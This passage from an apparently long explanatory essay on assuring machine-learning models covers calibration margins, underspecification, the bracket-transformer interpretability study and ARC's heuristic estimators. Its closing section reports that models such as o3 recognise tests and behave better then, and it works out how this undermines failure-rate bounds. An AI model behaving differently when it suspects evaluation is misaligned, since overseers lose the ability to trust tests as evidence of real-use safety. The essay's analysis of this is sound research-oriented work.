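| Weighting | The density ratio, and that outputs for given inputs have not changed | Average coverage on new cases | Fewer effective calibration runs, sometimes an infinite margin |
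| Adaptive adjustment | Nothing in advance, but the true result after each step | The long-run miss rate | Misses at unpredictable times |
| Adding M | The most that an update can change any run's score | Coverage for each new controller before it runs | A larger margin and new calibration runs every round |

The maze's 20 rounds needed 4,000 calibration runs. On a physical robot, these would take more than 13 hours, not counting resets. Adaptive adjustment could use the same 4,000 runs one at a time, and its miss rate would end up within half a percentage point of 10%, so the error would still exceed the margin in about 400 runs. The method might also set an infinite margin, which no moving robot can satisfy, so the robot would have to stay still until the margin became finite again.

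The corrected method's 95% confidence applies to each update separately. Over 20 updates, the permitted 5% chances of a bad calibration set add up to 100%, so the method gives no useful guarantee that every margin is valid. Dividing the 5% among the 20 updates, as in the Bonferroni correction, would give 95% confidence for the whole series but double the minimum number of runs per round from 150 to 300.

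If engineers also retrained the model of the robot's motion, M would not cover that change. They could recalculate the new model's errors along the recorded paths without running the robot again, and use those errors as the scores that set q_j. They would need to keep those paths out of the retraining data, or the errors would look too small. They would also need a new κ, because the retrained model changes both the commands and the errors.

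## Models with equal test scores and different rules

Training the same network twice on the same data, from different random starting weights, produces two different functions. The two usually have almost equal error on held-out data but may respond very differently to unfamiliar inputs. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) called a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently in use.

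One of their illustrations is a standard model of an epidemic. Its two adjustable numbers are β, the rate at which an infected person infects others, and D, the average number of days an infection lasts. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day. This rate is 0.1 both when β = 0.2 and D = 10 and when β = 0.6 and D = 2, so case counts from the first weeks fit both versions equally well. But the first version predicts that about 15% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second about 1.5%. Testing both versions on held-out early counts would not help to choose between them.

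The team found the same problem in ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. They trained 50 copies that differed only in their random seeds. On ordinary held-out photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On coarsely pixelated photographs, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. If those scores followed a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 copies would be about 11 points apart.

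Later work found that held-out accuracy is still often informative. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared many models on several kinds of shifted images and found that those that did better on familiar data usually did better on the shifted data too. The relationship was weaker for some artificial corruptions and for tissue images from new hospitals, and Teney and colleagues (2022) found real datasets on which it was sometimes reversed. These findings don't conflict with the ResNet-50 result, because a trend across models with very different accuracies gives little help in choosing among 50 that all score about 75.9%.

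### Three rules that fit the same brackets

Pixelated photographs show that models differ, but not what each has learned. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, used a task simple enough to find out. They trained 270 small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to accept or reject strings of up to 40 round brackets. Two rules fit the training data:

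- Equal count: accept a string if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones.
- Nesting: accept it only if, in addition, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones at any point, reading from the left.

Every training string satisfied both rules or neither. The unfamiliar test strings all had equal counts but improper nesting, so the two rules gave opposite answers. Some models followed a third rule on these strings and accepted any that started with an opening bracket.

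| String | Equal count | Nesting | First symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` (familiar) | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| `()))` (familiar) | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| `())(()` (unfamiliar) | Accept | Reject | Accept |
| `)(()` (unfamiliar) | Accept | Reject | Reject |

All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. On 1,000 unfamiliar strings, 66 models accepted every string, as the equal-count rule requires. Another 28 rejected at least 90% of the strings, including three that rejected all of them, and 18 followed the first-symbol rule. Many of the rest fell in between. Changing only the starting weights, or only the order of the training examples, could shift a model's rejection rate by more than 90 percentage points.

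The first-symbol rule would wrongly accept half of the familiar strings that should be rejected, so the first-symbol models must have been doing something else on familiar data. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early training and that the models had learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. It remained only in one-layer models trained without weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small.

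### Predicting the rule from familiar data

The researchers then tried to predict each model's rule from its internal calculations on familiar strings. At every position, each attention head in a transformer divides a total weight of 1 among that position and the earlier ones, and takes more information from positions with larger weights. These models gave their answers at a marker after the last bracket, so the researchers examined the weights there.

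In `()))`, the closing brackets outnumber the opening ones at the third and fourth positions, which the researchers call violations. A head that gives the four brackets weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4 separates the violations from the other positions, and so does a head that gives the violations the lower weights. The researchers counted a head as hierarchical if it separated the two kinds of position in at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both.

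Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected more than half of the unfamiliar strings. However, 32% of the models that rejected more than half had no hierarchical head, so checking for one would miss them.

A harder test compared three ways of predicting which models belonged to the nesting group. Each score below is the probability that a method ranks a random model from the nesting group above a random model from outside it, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

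| Information used | New models, known settings | New settings |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model has a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics of its attention weights | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Only its depth, number of heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the behavior of other models with the same settings was already known, it predicted a model's rule better than the model's attention did. For example, one-layer models never learned nesting. Attention was the better predictor only when the combination of depth and weight decay was new. An engineer with a new design is closer to that situation, but attention's score of 0.73 is modest.

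Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 79 larger transformers that turned English statements into questions. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front begins its question with "Doesn't", while one that moves the main clause's auxiliary begins with "Does". In the training sentences, the first auxiliary was always the main clause's. This time the sign was an attention head that gave the main auxiliary more than 0.2 of its attention in at least 80% of familiar sentences. Of the 59 models with such a head, about 76% followed the main-clause rule on new sentences. The published figures imply that about 67% of all 79 models did, so the sign is useful but far from decisive.

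### When removing attention gives the opposite answer

Researchers often check an explanation by ablation, which means disabling part of a network and measuring what changes. Li and colleagues made every head in the bracket models spread its attention evenly. If hierarchical heads carried out the nesting rule, this change should have made the models accept more of the unfamiliar strings.

That happened for models with heads that consistently favoured violations. Other heads, called sign-matching, favour violations only when the string ends on one, and otherwise favour the remaining positions. Models with these heads also tended to follow the nesting rule, but evening out the heads' attention made the models follow it more closely, so the heads apparently interfered with the rule. The researchers suggest that the heads are a side effect of learning to nest, or that they malfunction on unfamiliar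 strings.

The reversal depends on which strings the researchers used to classify the heads. It appeared when they classified heads by their behaviour on unfamiliar strings. When they used familiar strings, as they had for the predictions, ablating either type of head tended to reduce nesting. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings favoured violations on unfamiliar ones, so the two classifications group the heads differently. In the question task, ablating the relevant heads changed almost nothing.

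Ablation lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had substantial effects on unfamiliar strings, and the two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). This result is more worrying for assurance, because an engineer who ablated a head and saw no change on familiar data could easily conclude, wrongly, that the head doesn't matter in deployment.

### Whether an explanation can support a prediction

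The argument for looking inside a model is strongest when nobody can collect data from the conditions in which it will be used, as with the climate of 2070. If several models agree on every available case, more cases of the same kind cannot distinguish them. Engineers can restrict what the model is able to learn, as in the compositional radiation network, or look for differences in how the models process the cases they have. The second approach worked in the bracket experiment, but the researchers knew both candidate rules in advance and had hundreds of models to compare. They acknowledge that these conditions may not hold for real models.

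In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) argue that a model may predict a phenomenon well and an explanation may describe the model correctly, but the two together do not show that the model works as the phenomenon does, however good each becomes. Reliability is how well the model's outputs match what happened, and faithfulness is how well the explanation matches the model. Neither involves a comparison with the causes of the phenomenon, so evidence about those has to come from established theory, experiments or similar systems that scientists already understand.

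Oh and Jin accept that reliability can be enough for prediction. But under distribution shift, a model's record of reliability comes from the old conditions, and people often extend it to the new ones by assuming that the model has captured the right causes. An explanation can still help people reject a model. If an explanation had confirmed that ACE2's warming over land depended on rising carbon dioxide, climate scientists would have had reason, based largely on their knowledge of physics, to distrust in advance its runs over a warmer sea.

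In *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, Scorzato (2024) makes a broader objection to relying on test success. Infinitely many models fit any finite set of data, and every possible prediction follows from at least one of them. Every estimate of future error therefore depends on assumptions that the data cannot fully justify. Newton's laws, for example, passed two centuries of tests before physicists found conditions in which they fail.

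Scientists cannot prove their assumptions either, but Scorzato argues that they prefer models that explain many phenomena with few assumptions and parameters. By this standard a deep network is very complex. Nobody knows which details of its training matter, so its assumptions must include the starting weights and the training data. That makes it hard to say exactly what one is assessing, or which alternative models a fair estimate of uncertainty should include. He does not reject deep networks, because for many tasks no simpler model does as well.

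The bracket models support his point about details, because a change of random seed could change the rule. They also show how hard it is to turn a preference for simplicity into a training method. Weight decay is supposed to favour simpler solutions, but it pushed one-layer and three-layer models towards equal counting and two-layer models towards nesting. (Scorzato's measure concerns a model's assumptions, which is not the same as the size of its weights.)

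### Between proof and interpretation

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, is trying to derive numerical estimates from a network's internal structure without proving them. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* explains why proof seems too strict for large networks. A proof has to allow for every way parts of the network might interact, including interactions that don't meaningfully affect its behaviour. Each interaction adds a worst-case error, and the final bound becomes too loose to be useful. An explanation in words avoids this problem but doesn't give a number.

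A heuristic estimator would take a precisely defined quantity and a set of arguments about it, and return a best guess. It would treat parts of a calculation as unrelated until an argument shows a connection. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the idea with the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on to √120. With no further information, the estimator assumes an average of 4.5 for each digit, so it estimates the sum as 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 changes the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. Once the estimator has all 20 digits, it gives the true sum, 78. Unlike a proof, the estimate can be wrong before then.

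Estimating failure probabilities from a model's structure is attractive for assurance when failures are rare. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of all three is 10^−18, so a tester would need about 10^18 random samples to observe it. Someone who knew the structure could estimate each condition separately with about a million samples and multiply the results. This multiplication is valid only if the conditions are independent. If one unnoticed cause produced all three, the true probability could be close to one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. Glare that lasts for several images would cause the same kind of error in the TaxiNet calculation.

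The method has now outperformed sampling in a restricted setting. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies simple layered networks with random, untrained weights and normally distributed inputs. The program calculates the averages and correlations of each layer's values from those of the layer before, without running examples through the network. For a single ReLU unit whose input has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from ten thousand random samples would typically be off by about 0.006.

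For networks 256 units wide, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling when the network had two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient when it had four. With eight layers, they were less efficient than sampling when they tracked the most detailed set of correlations. They did particularly well on rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, one version estimated probabilities near 1 in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. That many samples would have a 1% chance of including such an event.

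None of this yet applies to a model anyone would deploy. Wu and colleagues have good guarantees only for random weights, and training gives the weights structure that the method may miss. They expect to need information about how training proceeded to handle trained networks. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* describes a related difficulty. The search for structure has to find a dangerous tendency that doesn't affect performance in training, without wasting effort on everything else that doesn't affect it. The current method also needs a formula for the distribution of inputs. An engineer could study a shift by changing the formula and recalculating, but would still have to know what shift to expect.

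### Models that recognise tests

Some language models can tell when they are being tested, so testing and use are different conditions for them. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that extra training had cut covert rule-breaking by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4% across 26 kinds of test. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they were probably being tested, and experiments indicated that this awareness reduced the misbehaviour, so the team could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models have since become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and recognises 90% of them. Of 3,000 tests without a failure, only about 300 would then be informative, and the upper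 bound on the model's failure rate in use would be 1% instead of 0.1%. If it recognised every test, no number of tests without a failure would put a bound on that rate.
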